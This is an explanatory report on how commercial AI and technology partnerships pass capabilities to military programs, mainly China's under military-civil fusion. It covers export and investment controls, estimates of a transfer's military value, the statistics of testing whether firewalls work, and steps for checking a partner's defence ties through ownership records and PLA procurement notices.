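# How commercial AI partnerships transfer capabilities to military programs, and which firewalls have worked

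## Dual-use technology, military-civil fusion and the forms of AI partnership

In a civilian AI partnership, companies, universities or governments share technology, staff or services for non-military purposes, but what they share can still end up in weapons, surveillance or command systems. Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an example of how closely academic and military work can be linked. In January 2024, its researchers published a study on using AI to run automated "kill webs" at sea, networks of weapons that adjust in real time as a battle changes. Six days later, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), announced that the university had won a contract to turn the idea into a working system, the Wall Street Journal's Josh Chin reported in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (2025).

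Shanghai Jiao Tong counts as a civilian university because no military or security body supervises it, but it has worked with the defence sector for years. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) report that it received 15 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024 and has cooperation agreements with China's main state aircraft and shipbuilding groups. The research firm Kharon found that military observers were present in one of its materials laboratories between 2011 and 2014, while scientists there developed parts for an aircraft meant to fly at five times the speed of sound. The University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong after a US House committee drew attention to those defence ties in September 2024.

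### Diversion, lawful spillover and declared supply

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, and most AI qualifies. For outsiders, the label matters less than how easily they can distinguish the civilian use from the military one. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, calls this property distinguishability. According to Kot, it depends on both the technology and the country that holds it, specifically how far private firms answer to the state and how closely the civilian and military industries are integrated.

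A leak occurs when a capability from a partnership presented as civilian reaches a military program. Some leaks are diversion, meaning military use that breaks the terms of a licence or contract. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI for defence, which is diversion if the suppliers' terms prohibited it. Other leaks are lawful spillover, meaning military benefit that no term of the partnership forbids. *Beyond Fusion* (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, 2024) reports that China's newest aircraft carrier, the Fujian, shares assembly facilities with commercial ships, some of them for foreign customers. A foreign shipping line that orders a vessel from such a yard may break no rule, but its money helps keep a warship builder busy.

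Whether a transfer is diversion or spillover depends on what the seller's licence or contract said at the time. Tobin and colleagues also mention the discovery of American semiconductor technology in a Chinese supercomputer designed for hypersonic missile work. That case could be either, and the missile work benefits equally in both. The difference matters to the person running a partnership because it determines the available remedies. Someone who finds diversion can revoke a licence, stop deliveries or sue. Lawful spillover breaks no terms, so the only options are to write tighter terms beforehand or not sign.

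The kill-web contract is declared military supply, so it belongs in neither class. The PLA announced the award and the university took the work openly, as an American company does when it signs a contract with the Pentagon. Any leak would have come earlier, through the university's foreign partners, if something that Michigan's staff taught or shared fed into the military work. An award notice identifies the winner, the project and often the price, but not whether that happened. A foreign partner can still learn from a declared contract that the university has military customers, which ought to change the terms of any joint project.

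### What crosses in each form of partnership

A US State Department report of August 2025, which Asia Times summarised in June 2026, lists the civilian routes by which China acquires American technology: investment, joint ventures, technology imports, academic partnerships and the recruitment of skilled people. It also describes a coercive route, in which China makes technology transfer a condition of entering its market. Anyone approving such a deal needs to know what each form would transfer.

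- A licence gives another party permission to use a technology, and documents cross: drawings, source code, sometimes the trained parameters of a model.
- A joint venture is a company that two or more parents own together, and know-how crosses along with goods and documents, because the parents usually send their own engineers to get it working.
- A shared subsidiary is a unit in the partner's corporate group that serves both the civilian venture and military customers; know-how crosses inside the group, with no further export for anyone to check.
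- A joint laboratory puts researchers from both sides on the same problem, and what crosses is mostly know-how, including the failed attempts that never reach a published paper.
- A cloud or model contract sells services, such as computing time or a model's answers, while the chips and the model's parameters stay with the supplier.
- An investment sends money to a company, and the investor may get information and influence back through a board seat or access to the engineers.

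In practice, deals combine these forms. A joint venture often comes with a licence, and an investor may ask for a joint laboratory. The combination matters because some of what is transferred is harder to control than the rest. An inspector can count machines and a contract can require the return of documents, but nobody can take back the know-how an engineer has gained through practice, which researchers call tacit knowledge.

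Shared subsidiaries matter especially in China because of how its defence groups are structured. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), which won more PLA contracts for AI than any other state-owned company in McFaul and colleagues' data, has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. A foreign firm can work in good faith with one of these subsidiaries without ever dealing with the part of CETC that makes radars.

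### From civil-military integration to military-civil fusion

China's leaders have wanted their civilian and defence industries to help each other for decades, though at first the help went mainly from defence to civilian industry. Deng Xiaoping's strategy of civil-military integration, begun in 1978, encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, to boost the civilian economy and make the defence sector more efficient. Private companies had little part in it. According to Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (CNAS, 2021), the PLA kept buying from the usual state conglomerates through the 1990s and 2000s, in some cases apparently because of graft and familiarity, even where better private suppliers may have existed.

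Hu Jintao introduced the newer phrase in 2007, when he told the 17th Party Congress that China should take a path of "military-civilian fusion with Chinese characteristics". Military-civil fusion is the policy of joining the civilian and defence sectors so that each can use the other's technology. According to CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, integration had concentrated on defence technology, while fusion involved much wider coordination of resources and research. Fusion appeared four times in the Five-Year Plan for 2011–2015 and ten times in the next one.

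Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. Two years later he set up a central commission to run it, with himself in charge, and the provinces copied the arrangement. A strategy outline followed in 2018, but the government has never published it in full. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a US congressional commission, describes how fusion was carried out below that level. In 2015 the PLA opened a website for its procurement notices, so that companies beyond its established suppliers could see what it wanted. In 2017 it created a small unit in Shenzhen to buy commercial technology quickly, probably modeled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. There were also joint laboratories, industrial zones, competitions for drone and robot makers, and many investment funds. Kania and Laskai put the announced total of those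 funds at more than $68.5 billion, but warn that some do not spend what they raise and may overstate how much they raised.

Xi seems to have last used the phrase "military-civil fusion" in public in 2019, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 essay in The Diplomat. The Five-Year Plan outlines of March 2021 and 13 March 2026 both left it out. Liza Tobin, a China director at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, attributes the phrase's disappearance to American pressure. "We made it radioactive," she told The Wire China for *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024). She helped apply that pressure and may overstate its effect. McFaul and colleagues say only that the reasons are unclear.

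There is better evidence that the policy itself has continued. The Communist Party's charter still listed the strategy after its 2022 revision, and provincial fusion commissions were still at work in 2025. A Qingdao laboratory co-founded by the PLA Navy Submarine Academy changed its name from the Joint Laboratory for Maritime Military-Civil Fusion to the Joint Laboratory for Applied Marine Science and Technology, but continued its undersea warfare research. Official texts now refer to an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", which Xi tied to fusion in 2017. Anyone who vets a Chinese partner by searching its website for "military-civil fusion" will therefore miss a good deal, and more in recent documents than in those from 2016.

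### Compulsion or incentive

American officials have often described fusion as a legal duty. Mike Pence, then vice president, said in October 2019 that all companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military", and Mike Pompeo, as secretary of state, repeated the point a few months later. If they were right, foreign partners could not treat any Chinese company as truly private, and every civilian deal would indirectly be a military one.

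More careful versions of this view rest on the party's influence over firms, whether or not a statute backs it. CNA's *Fused Together* (2024) describes a decade in which the party greatly increased its ability to monitor private firms and sway their decisions. Tobin and colleagues write of "nominally private" enterprises. In a December 2025 letter to the US defence secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) treated GenScript's internal party committee, some of whose officers are also senior managers at the biotechnology company, as a sign of military-civil fusion.

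Kania and Laskai found no Chinese law that requires companies to transfer technology to the military. The 2017 amendment that people cite was to the party's charter, which binds party members, and it only lists fusion among other strategies. The National Security Law does require companies to safeguard national security, but its terms are too vague to work as a system of compulsory transfer. A 2018 draft of a fusion law stalled. Chinese experts themselves complain that the policy lacks legal standing, which they would be unlikely to do if companies already had this duty.

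Their second argument is that coercion has limits. They accept that the party-state can force a company to hand over a particular technology if it wants it badly enough, whatever the law says, but Kania argued in her 2023 testimony that this does not scale. A modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and firms can stall when ordered to cooperate. When regulators demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, it stalled, then delivered the data as paper printouts. So Beijing has mostly relied on money, contracts and easier licensing, with modest results. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2 per cent of private high-tech firms did defence work, mainly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010.

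That figure is old. By 2023, Kania thought the share had probably risen. The CSET procurement data include hundreds of PLA suppliers that report no state ownership, though a count of suppliers doesn't show the share of all firms. Major General Zhang Zhan of the National University of Defence Technology has called for a bigger private role in military research to stop sanctions from "strangling" it, as Liu reported in *Private firms can help stop Western sanctions from ‘strangling’ China’s military*.

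Pence and Pompeo disagree with Kania less than their speeches suggest, because they were mostly describing what the state could do to any firm, while Kania was describing what most firms actually do. When assessing a partner, the state's power to compel matters most if the firm has something the PLA wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. For an ordinary software company, the low rate of participation is a better starting point, until evidence about that company changes the assessment. A party committee is weak evidence, since many firms that sell nothing to the military also have one.

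As of 2021, companies in China with foreign investors could not obtain the licences they needed to participate fully in military work. A joint venture with a foreign shareholder was therefore unlikely to supply arms itself, and its Chinese parent was the company to watch.

None of this is unique to China. Chinese scholars also call the American system military-civil fusion, and think the United States has carried it furthest. The Pentagon awarded $200 million contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and American forces used Anthropic's Claude in their targeting system during the 2026 campaign against Iran. Tobin and colleagues reject the comparison, arguing that American companies take part voluntarily and that China's system is opaque and coercive. The difference is real, but it has been less clear since March 2026, when the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain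 risk because the company would not lift its limits on uses such as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

### The legal tools

Doubt about who is really civilian has shaped American export law. From the 1990s, Washington's policy was to approve dual-use exports to China for civilian users and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's military. Kot argues that this policy became untenable as officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian from military users, and that they moved towards restrictions on the whole country, most visibly in the October 2022 controls on advanced chips. Kot's evidence is a single case, so it cannot show that the same doubt would change other governments' policies.

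The basic instrument is the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad, often with conditions on who may use it and for what. In the United States, the Commerce Department issues licences for dual-use goods, software and technical data. The law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the exporting country as an export, called a deemed export, so a laboratory may need a licence to show a design to a visiting foreign researcher. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence, even for many items that would not otherwise require one.

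Other rules cover investment. CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviews foreign investment in American companies for security risks and can demand changes to a deal. Outbound investment rules prohibit American investors from taking certain stakes in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies, and require them to notify the Treasury of others. The Pentagon also keeps a list of Chinese military companies, the 1260H list, which had 188 firms in June 2026 after the addition of Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Listed firms lose access to US defence contracts, but the listing does not by itself restrict their ordinary trade.

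## Measuring what a transfer is worth and whether a firewall worked

Licences, listings and investment reviews lead to lost sales, abandoned research or extra staff work, so the people who impose them need to estimate what they prevent. Counting everything a partner received overstates this, because some of it would have reached the military by another route. A better measure is how much sooner the military got the capability, or how much better the capability was, than if there had been no partnership.

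The value of a transfer can only be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the partnership. Time is the most convenient unit. If an army fields a drone-detection system in 2026 that it would otherwise have fielded in 2028, the partnership saved it two years. A gain in quality can also be measured as the time the army would have needed to reach that quality on its own.

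### A four-factor estimate

The estimate needs four numbers.

- The chance of diversion is a probability between 0 and 1. In a deal open to lawful spillover, the chance of spillover takes its place and will usually be higher.
- The time the technology could save is how many months ahead it would put a fully capable recipient that had no other source.
- Absorption is the recipient's ability to turn acquired technology into a working military system, written here as the share of those months it would really save.
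- Backfill is another supplier providing what a restricted supplier no longer can, written here as the share of the saving that would have come from elsewhere anyway.

Multiplying them gives the expected gain:

expected gain = chance of diversion × time saved × absorption × (1 − backfill)

In an example with invented numbers, a company is considering a joint project on image-recognition software with a foreign university. Its staff estimate a 30 per cent chance that the software will be diverted to military use, where it could save a program 24 months. They expect the program to realise half of that saving, and that it could get 60 per cent of the benefit from other suppliers anyway. The expected gain to the program is 0.3 × 24 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.44 months.

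That figure is an average. In the example, the military has a 70 per cent chance of gaining nothing and a 30 per cent chance of gaining 4.8 months. A firewall that cut the chance of diversion to 15 per cent would reduce the average gain by 0.72 months, which may matter a lot for a missile seeker and very little for a payroll system.

The factors are also rarely independent, since a military has most reason to divert what it cannot buy elsewhere. Suppose half of the company's projects involve common technology, with a 10 per cent chance of diversion and 90 per cent backfill, and half involve scarce technology, with a 50 per cent chance of diversion and 30 per cent backfill. The averages are still 30 and 60 per cent, so multiplying them gives the same 1.44 months. Calculating each group separately gives 0.12 months for the common technology and 4.2 for the scarce, an average of 2.16. The projects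 that matter most are therefore hard to identify from portfolio averages, so each project needs its own estimate.

Backfill also depends on who makes the decision. If one company refuses a deal, a competitor may sign it the next week. A government that binds all its companies faces less backfill, and a group of governments that does the same faces even less.

### What the aerospace studies could measure

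Western firms have worked with China's aircraft makers for decades, and until 2008 the state groups that built China's civil aircraft also built its military ones. If the military value of civil cooperation were easy to measure, it should be measurable in this industry. *Ready for Takeoff* (Cliff, Ohlandt and Yang, 2011), a study from the American research organisation RAND, concluded that foreign involvement had "unquestionably" contributed to China's civil aerospace sector and therefore to China's military capabilities.

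Machining parts to a Western manufacturer's specifications trains workers who may later machine parts for fighters, and the revenue can pay for better tools for both civilian and military production. In 1997 the European firm Eurocopter won a contract to help China develop a six-tonne transport helicopter. No such transport appeared, and Cliff and colleagues believe China used what it learned for the Z-10 attack helicopter, which is in the same weight class.

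They could not say how much civil cooperation had contributed, because nobody could separate its effect from everything else that was helping China's military industry. China's defence spending had quintupled in real terms since 1995, Russian and Israeli firms were giving its military industry direct technical help, its companies could buy modern parts around the world, and its spies were stealing designs. They based their policy advice instead on their judgement that a ban by the United States alone would slow China's military aerospace development only a little, because European and Asian companies would take the business. They recommended restricting only technology that no other country could supply, or whose other suppliers would join the restrictions.

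A second RAND study, *Chinese Investment in U.S. Aviation* (Ohlandt, Morris and colleagues, 2017), is more reassuring but addresses a narrower question. It judged the direct military implications "minimal", based on consultations with nine experts and a review of 12 mergers and acquisitions, three joint ventures and nine other agreements or failed deals since 2005. Most of these involved makers of small private aircraft, and a fighter manufacturer can learn very little from piston engines and fibreglass bodies. Two of the American firms made light helicopters that might have improved Chinese military scouts, but similar machines were on sale elsewhere.

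The experts disagreed more about the joint ventures supplying China's C919 airliner. Some worried about engines and avionics (an aircraft's onboard electronics), while others trusted export controls and the companies' interest in guarding their designs. Two experts pointed out that the C919's central avionics system descends from one developed for the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft. They took this as a sign that civilian and military aviation overlap more than the small-aircraft deals suggest, but had no evidence that military technology had been transferred.

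A firewall may also partly explain the small effect. Ohlandt and colleagues think American export and investment rules are probably why Chinese buyers kept to small firms with older technology. If they are right, the rules kept the most dangerous deals out of the sample, so the harmlessness of the remaining deals is not a reason to relax the rules.

### Jet engines and the limits of absorption

Jet engines are the best test of absorption because China has had foreign help with them for half a century. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold it the rights and machinery to build the Spey, a fighter engine. In *Powering Proliferation*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues report that China was expected to start production in about ten years. It produced a homegrown version only in 2013, with tooling and manufacturing support from Rolls-Royce.

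Chinese intelligence officers recruited Western engine specialists and obtained trade secrets, but Holderness and colleagues found that Chinese firms had been unable to make good use of the stolen information. The firms lacked people with decades of practice and still imported the most complex machine tools from countries such as Germany and Japan. When the study appeared, Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones.

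That gap has since narrowed. China began developing its most advanced fighter engine, the WS-15, in the late 1990s and first flew it in a J-20 stealth fighter in 2022. Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) reports that the aircraft's manufacturer released pictures in January 2026 of a J-20A whose exhausts match the WS-15. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* (2026) describes the fighter as now entering service with that engine, though the engine's reliability is still unproven.

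Specialists disagree about how much the foreign engines contributed. Narayanan (2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development*, an analysis for the defence publisher Janes, doubts that imports and reverse engineering helped much. He credits a national engine plan, the 2016 merger of China's scattered engine makers and more independent research. Holderness and colleagues think licensed production gave Chinese industry tools and know-how that it later used in its own designs, but they also cite Chinese analysts who concluded in 2017 that imitation had held the industry back. If those analysts are right, a transfer can slow the recipient down by keeping its engineers copying when they could be learning to design.

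A partner's absorption also changes over time, so its old record is a poor guide to what it can absorb now. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributed China's better weapons to improved manufacturing combined with access to foreign technology. A factory that could not use a design in 1990 may be able to use it today, and may still have the drawings. An absorption score therefore needs updating for as long as the partner keeps what it received.

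### Does imitation pay?

The engine story fits a more general theory from *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), which holds that copying saves time only if the copier can acquire the necessary production skills fairly easily and the inventor's know-how spreads fairly easily. Both conditions held around 1900. Japan's navy relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905, yet by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

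Complexity has since made both conditions much harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Every added component can interfere with the others, and much of the skill in preventing this is tacit and spread across large teams. Stolen drawings may be out of date or leave out the production steps, and in a jet engine an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter.

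Gilli and Gilli tested the theory on two cases. Imperial Germany quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship despite serious obstacles, while China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite foreign investment, open trade and extensive spying. The cases are a century apart and differ in many ways besides complexity, so the comparison is suggestive at best. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli said that China's most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests after it had spent more than $20 billion in a decade. The J-20's new engine has since weakened this example by showing that China eventually succeeded, but it came about two decades after the F-22 entered service, which is consistent with copying being slow.

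The theory also covers only the most advanced weapons. A military can gain a great deal from much less advanced systems, which are easier to copy. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had almost faded, and took this as a sign that people had exaggerated how easily drones would spread. Within a few years, cheap drones were central to the war in Ukraine.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) reaches a related view by studying general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. These technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and deliver their full benefits only after other inventions and organisations adapt to them. Ding and Dafoe argue that the advantage goes to militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology, and that the largest effects take decades to arrive. Some scholars instead expect these technologies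 to narrow the gap between armies, because commercial firms spread them widely.

Their evidence comes from the electrification of warfare. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Russia's military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own, and the First World War cut off its imports. At Tannenberg in 1914, its army lacked radio equipment and people trained to encrypt messages, so the Germans could read its marching orders.

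Russia's general backwardness might explain this just as well, so Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which need a narrower set of skills. Russia stayed much closer to Britain in submarines, which makes the industrial explanation more plausible. They accept, though, that one technology in one period cannot prove a general rule.

By their argument, one diverted item, such as one dynamo, is worth little to a military without the industry to use it. But a partnership that trains hundreds of engineers, or helps build up a country's whole AI industry, could strengthen that country's military years later without any diversion. The four-factor estimate works reasonably well for a single diverted item. It mostly misses these broader gains, and a firewall around a product would miss them too, because there is no particular item to trace.

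### Whether AI is easier to absorb

A copy of an AI model's parameters performs as well as the original on suitable chips, whereas a drawing of a jet engine's turbine blade is a long way from a working blade. In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey of OpenAI argues that general-purpose models also make it cheaper to switch from civilian to military uses. His example is a model trained to help with medical diagnosis, which could be adapted for battlefield triage. Hickey acknowledges that some costs remain, including research for the specific military use, fitting the model to hardware, testing it and making it work with existing defence systems.

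How much those costs matter depends on the job. An intelligence office that wants to translate documents or summarise reports needs little beyond the model and some computers, so absorption is nearly complete. It can also tolerate mistakes that a weapon designer can't. Andrea and Mauro Gilli pointed out in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Where several suppliers offer similar models, though, backfill is also high, so one supplier's refusal may make very little difference to the customer.

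A model that picks out targets for a missile is closer to the engine case. The military needs sensor data recorded in realistic conditions, a connection to the weapon, and trials against jamming and deception. Copying the model's parameters provides none of these. Models that write and test code should shorten the software work, a change neither Gilli and Gilli nor Ding and Dafoe allowed for, but live trials will still take time. Once a comparable model is publicly available, a partnership leaks more value through its field data, its test results and the engineers who know how to integrate a model than through the model itself.

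### Showing that a firewall worked

Testing whether a firewall prevents leaks requires evidence of how often breaches occur, which an estimate of a leak's value to the military doesn't provide. A licence condition could halve the number of breaches and still leave the military no worse off if other suppliers fill the gap.

The simplest test of a firewall is to compare breaches before and after it was introduced. The comparison misleads when something else changed at the same time, as China's defence budget did while Western firms were working with Chinese aircraft makers. A partner may also attempt more diversion as it grows more capable, and then a firewall that works will look like a failure.

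A matched comparison deals with some of this. The evaluator compares partnerships with and without the firewall that date from the same years and involve similar technology and similar partners. Ding and Dafoe similarly compare two technologies in the same countries and period in their check on submarines. But companies tend to put the strongest firewalls around their riskiest projects, so the partnerships with firewalls may have more breaches for reasons unrelated to the firewall.

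Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether a firewall worked. Suppose a firewall cuts the breach rate from 20 to 10 per cent. Among 30 partnerships without the firewall and 30 with it, an evaluator would expect six breaches and three, a difference that often arises by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the evaluator would need about 200 partnerships in each group, more than most companies will ever have.

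Audits give more direct evidence. Auditors can check access logs, locate equipment and interview staff, so they can learn both that a breach happened and how. But the number of breaches they find depends on how hard they look, and they don't count the deals that a rule deterred. Several experts consulted by Ohlandt and colleagues said the prospect of a CFIUS review had been enough to end some deals. Applications for export and investment approval are confidential, and many investors never apply, so this effect may be large yet leave almost no record.

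### What a clean record proves

A firewall that reduces breaches can appear to increase them if detection improves at the same time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 breaches occur across 100 partnerships and a weak audit finds four of them. The company then installs a firewall with proper monitoring. Breaches fall to ten, but the monitors find eight, so the reported number doubles even though the actual number has halved.

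The opposite mistake is to treat a clean record as proof of safety. Suppose a company monitors 30 partnerships and finds no breach. If the true breach rate were 10 per cent and the monitors caught everything, the chance of a clean record would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. A rate much above 10 per cent is therefore unlikely, but a rate just below it is compatible with the record. Ten per cent is roughly the 95 per cent upper limit on the breach rate, which can be approximated by dividing three by the number of cases.

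If the monitors catch only half of all breaches, a true breach rate of 20 per cent produces the same record as a 10 per cent rate with perfect detection, so the limit doubles to about 20 per cent. The table shows approximately the highest breach rate consistent with a clean record.

| Cases with no breach found | Every breach detected | Half detected | One in ten detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% | no useful limit |
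| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |

These limits assume that the cases are independent. Thirty projects with the same partner are closer to one case than to thirty, since a partner that decides to cheat may do so in all of them.

In the earlier example, a company that set the chance of diversion at zero because of its 30 clean cases would calculate an expected gain of zero. But those cases are still consistent with a 20 per cent chance, which gives an expected gain of 0.96 months, two-thirds of the original estimate.

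The detection rate is thus worth measuring separately. One way is to plant test breaches, such as an unauthorised request for a restricted file, and count how many the monitors report. Another is to run two separate audits and compare them. Suppose one team finds eight breaches and another finds six, four of which are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the breaches on the first team's list, so it probably finds about half of all breaches. Since it found six, the total is roughly 12. The two teams together found ten different breaches, so about two remain undiscovered. The method works only if the teams search in different ways. If both start from the partner's inventory, both will miss whatever the partner left off it, and the estimate will be too low.

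## Checking a partner's military ties

The chance of diversion depends partly on who the partner is, and a company can learn much of this from public records before signing an agreement. The six steps are to identify the legal entity, trace its parents and subsidiaries, search military procurement awards, check defence licences and official lists, read patents and co-authored papers, and write down what remains unknown. These steps apply to partners in any country, but most of the published research concerns China.

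Chinese defence suppliers leave more public evidence of their military ties than an outsider might expect. *Open Arms* (Angliviel de la Beaumelle, Spevack and Thorne, 2019), a study for the nonprofit research organisation C4ADS, explains that military-civil fusion works only if commercial firms can find out what the PLA wants and the PLA can find out what they sell. The PLA therefore publishes tenders, and companies advertise their licences and military customers.

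### The legal entity and its owners

A partner's English name is often a poor search term. McFaul and colleagues point out that a more literal translation of Sichuan Tengden, which has sold combat drones to the PLA Rocket Force, would be Sichuan Tengdun. A search for one spelling may therefore miss records under the other. Beijing Jiao Tong and Shanghai Jiao Tong are separate universities, and both have PLA contracts. Searching for the registered name in Chinese characters avoids most of these mistakes. Every Chinese company also has an 18-character registration code, and searching for that avoids nearly all of them.

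Reading the partner's Chinese website alongside the English one also helps. Beijing Highlander makes ship electronics and has had subsidiaries or research partners in at least ten countries. On its Chinese site, the company said that it sold to the PLA Navy, held military production licences, and treated military-civil fusion as a core part of its strategy. Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues found none of this on the English site, apart from one line naming coastguards among its customers.

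The next step is to trace the shareholders up to the final owner, then back down to the other companies that owner controls. *How Some Chinese Companies Obscure Ties to China*, from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, does this for two American brands. In 2010 Teledyne sold its Alabama aircraft-engine business, now Continental Aerospace Technologies, to Technify Motor (USA). AVIC, the state group that builds China's military aircraft, had set up Technify to make the purchase. Zhejiang Dingli bought a quarter of the other brand, MEC Aerial Work Platforms, in 2018 and owned all of it by 2024. Dingli had held clearances for defence work since 2013, and its third-largest customer in 2012 was a PLA unit.

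Knowing who owns a partner also changes the estimate of its technology's military value. In a 2017 study of Chinese aviation deals, RAND saw little military value in piston engines, which Continental makes. But ITIF quotes a Chinese defence supplier that partly credited AVIC's purchase of Continental for China's progress on engines for combat drones. This is weak evidence, because a supplier has reasons to flatter AVIC, but it suggests that RAND's judgement needs another look now that drones matter so much.

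A check that looks only for majority owners can miss a partner's military ties. One business database puts the Chinese state's share of Continental at 46.4 per cent, although AVIC controls the company. Ties can also continue after a company gives up its shares in a subsidiary. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, gave up its shares in its subsidiary iFlytek Digital in 2021, but McFaul and colleagues cite reports that iFlytek executives were behind the new owners. iFlytek Digital won 20 AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, the most of any supplier that reports no state ownership.

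Tracing ownership quickly produces a long list. Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues began with 51 known participants in China's defence industry, added their direct shareholders and subsidiaries, and ended with more than 1,650 organisations. Many of these may never have sold anything to the military, so the next step is to look for sales to it.

### Procurement awards

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 in which the PLA announced the winner of an AI-related contract. They searched for Chinese keywords such as "target recognition" and "swarm", used an OpenAI model to classify each notice separately, and decided by hand when the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition of AI-related included drones, simulators and data systems as well as AI models.

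The notices name 1,560 winners. The study concentrates on the 338 that won at least two contracts after McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies. Before that adjustment, there were 439 repeat winners. Of the 338, 243 (72%) were nontraditional vendors, which report no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. The vast majority of the vendors and research institutions were not under US sanctions, so a company that searched only the sanctions lists would have cleared them.

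Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that state a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Among repeat winners, state-owned enterprises averaged about $747,000 per contract and nontraditional vendors about $170,000. The state-owned enterprises won fewer awards but earned more than twice as much in total. Even a small award deserves attention, because a supplier that does well on a public contract can get invitation-only work that never appears in a public tender.

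The number of notices also rose, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. This comparison leaves out January to April because some records from early 2023 are missing. The increase is 20 per cent, although McFaul and colleagues report 16 per cent. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5 per cent.

Repeating this search for a single partner has the same limits as the study. Public notices leave out classified purchases, so the data almost certainly understate what the PLA buys. Companies report their own ownership, and McFaul and colleagues think many of the nontraditional vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state. They did not classify the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract. Another 2,229 bid without winning, and each notice names at most three bidders. A losing bid is evidence that a company wants military work, so the search should cover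 bidders as well as winners.

The award data can also be used to test the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker, which rates more than 150 Chinese research institutions by their defence ties. Of the 51 universities with at least two AI-related PLA contracts, the tracker rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and left out eight. A foreign university that refused only partners with the two highest ratings would have accepted 22 of the 51. One of these was East China Normal University, which was rated low risk but had five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. The tracker first appeared in 2019, and the institute announced an update in August 2025, so outdated ratings may explain some of the misses.

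### Requests for proposals and the DeepSeek tenders

Requests for proposals appear before the PLA chooses a supplier and usually give more detail about what it wants than award notices do. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. The requests included a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, tools for making and detecting deepfakes, and software for recovering deleted data. None of the requests was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets, and many called for delivery within three to six months.

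The PLA aimed these requests especially at companies that had not worked with it before, so a commercial partner with no defence history could pass a check in January and be supplying the PLA by July. Comparing the requests with the partner's own products also helps, since a firm whose software closely matches several of them is more likely to be approached.

A request shows intent, but the PLA may never have received what it asked for. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by technology or military task, because many were vague or covered several at once, so their study cannot show where the PLA puts most of its effort. The documents have since gone offline, and they withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations. Anyone who finds a notice about a partner should save a dated copy. Commercial archives may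 hold some of the missing documents. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020.

Tenders that name a product are easy to misread. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Lau (2025) found that dozens of PLA procurement documents within six months called for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private computer firm that may work on classified projects. Cheung and Lau acknowledge that dozens of documents is a small number compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the procurement site posts every day.

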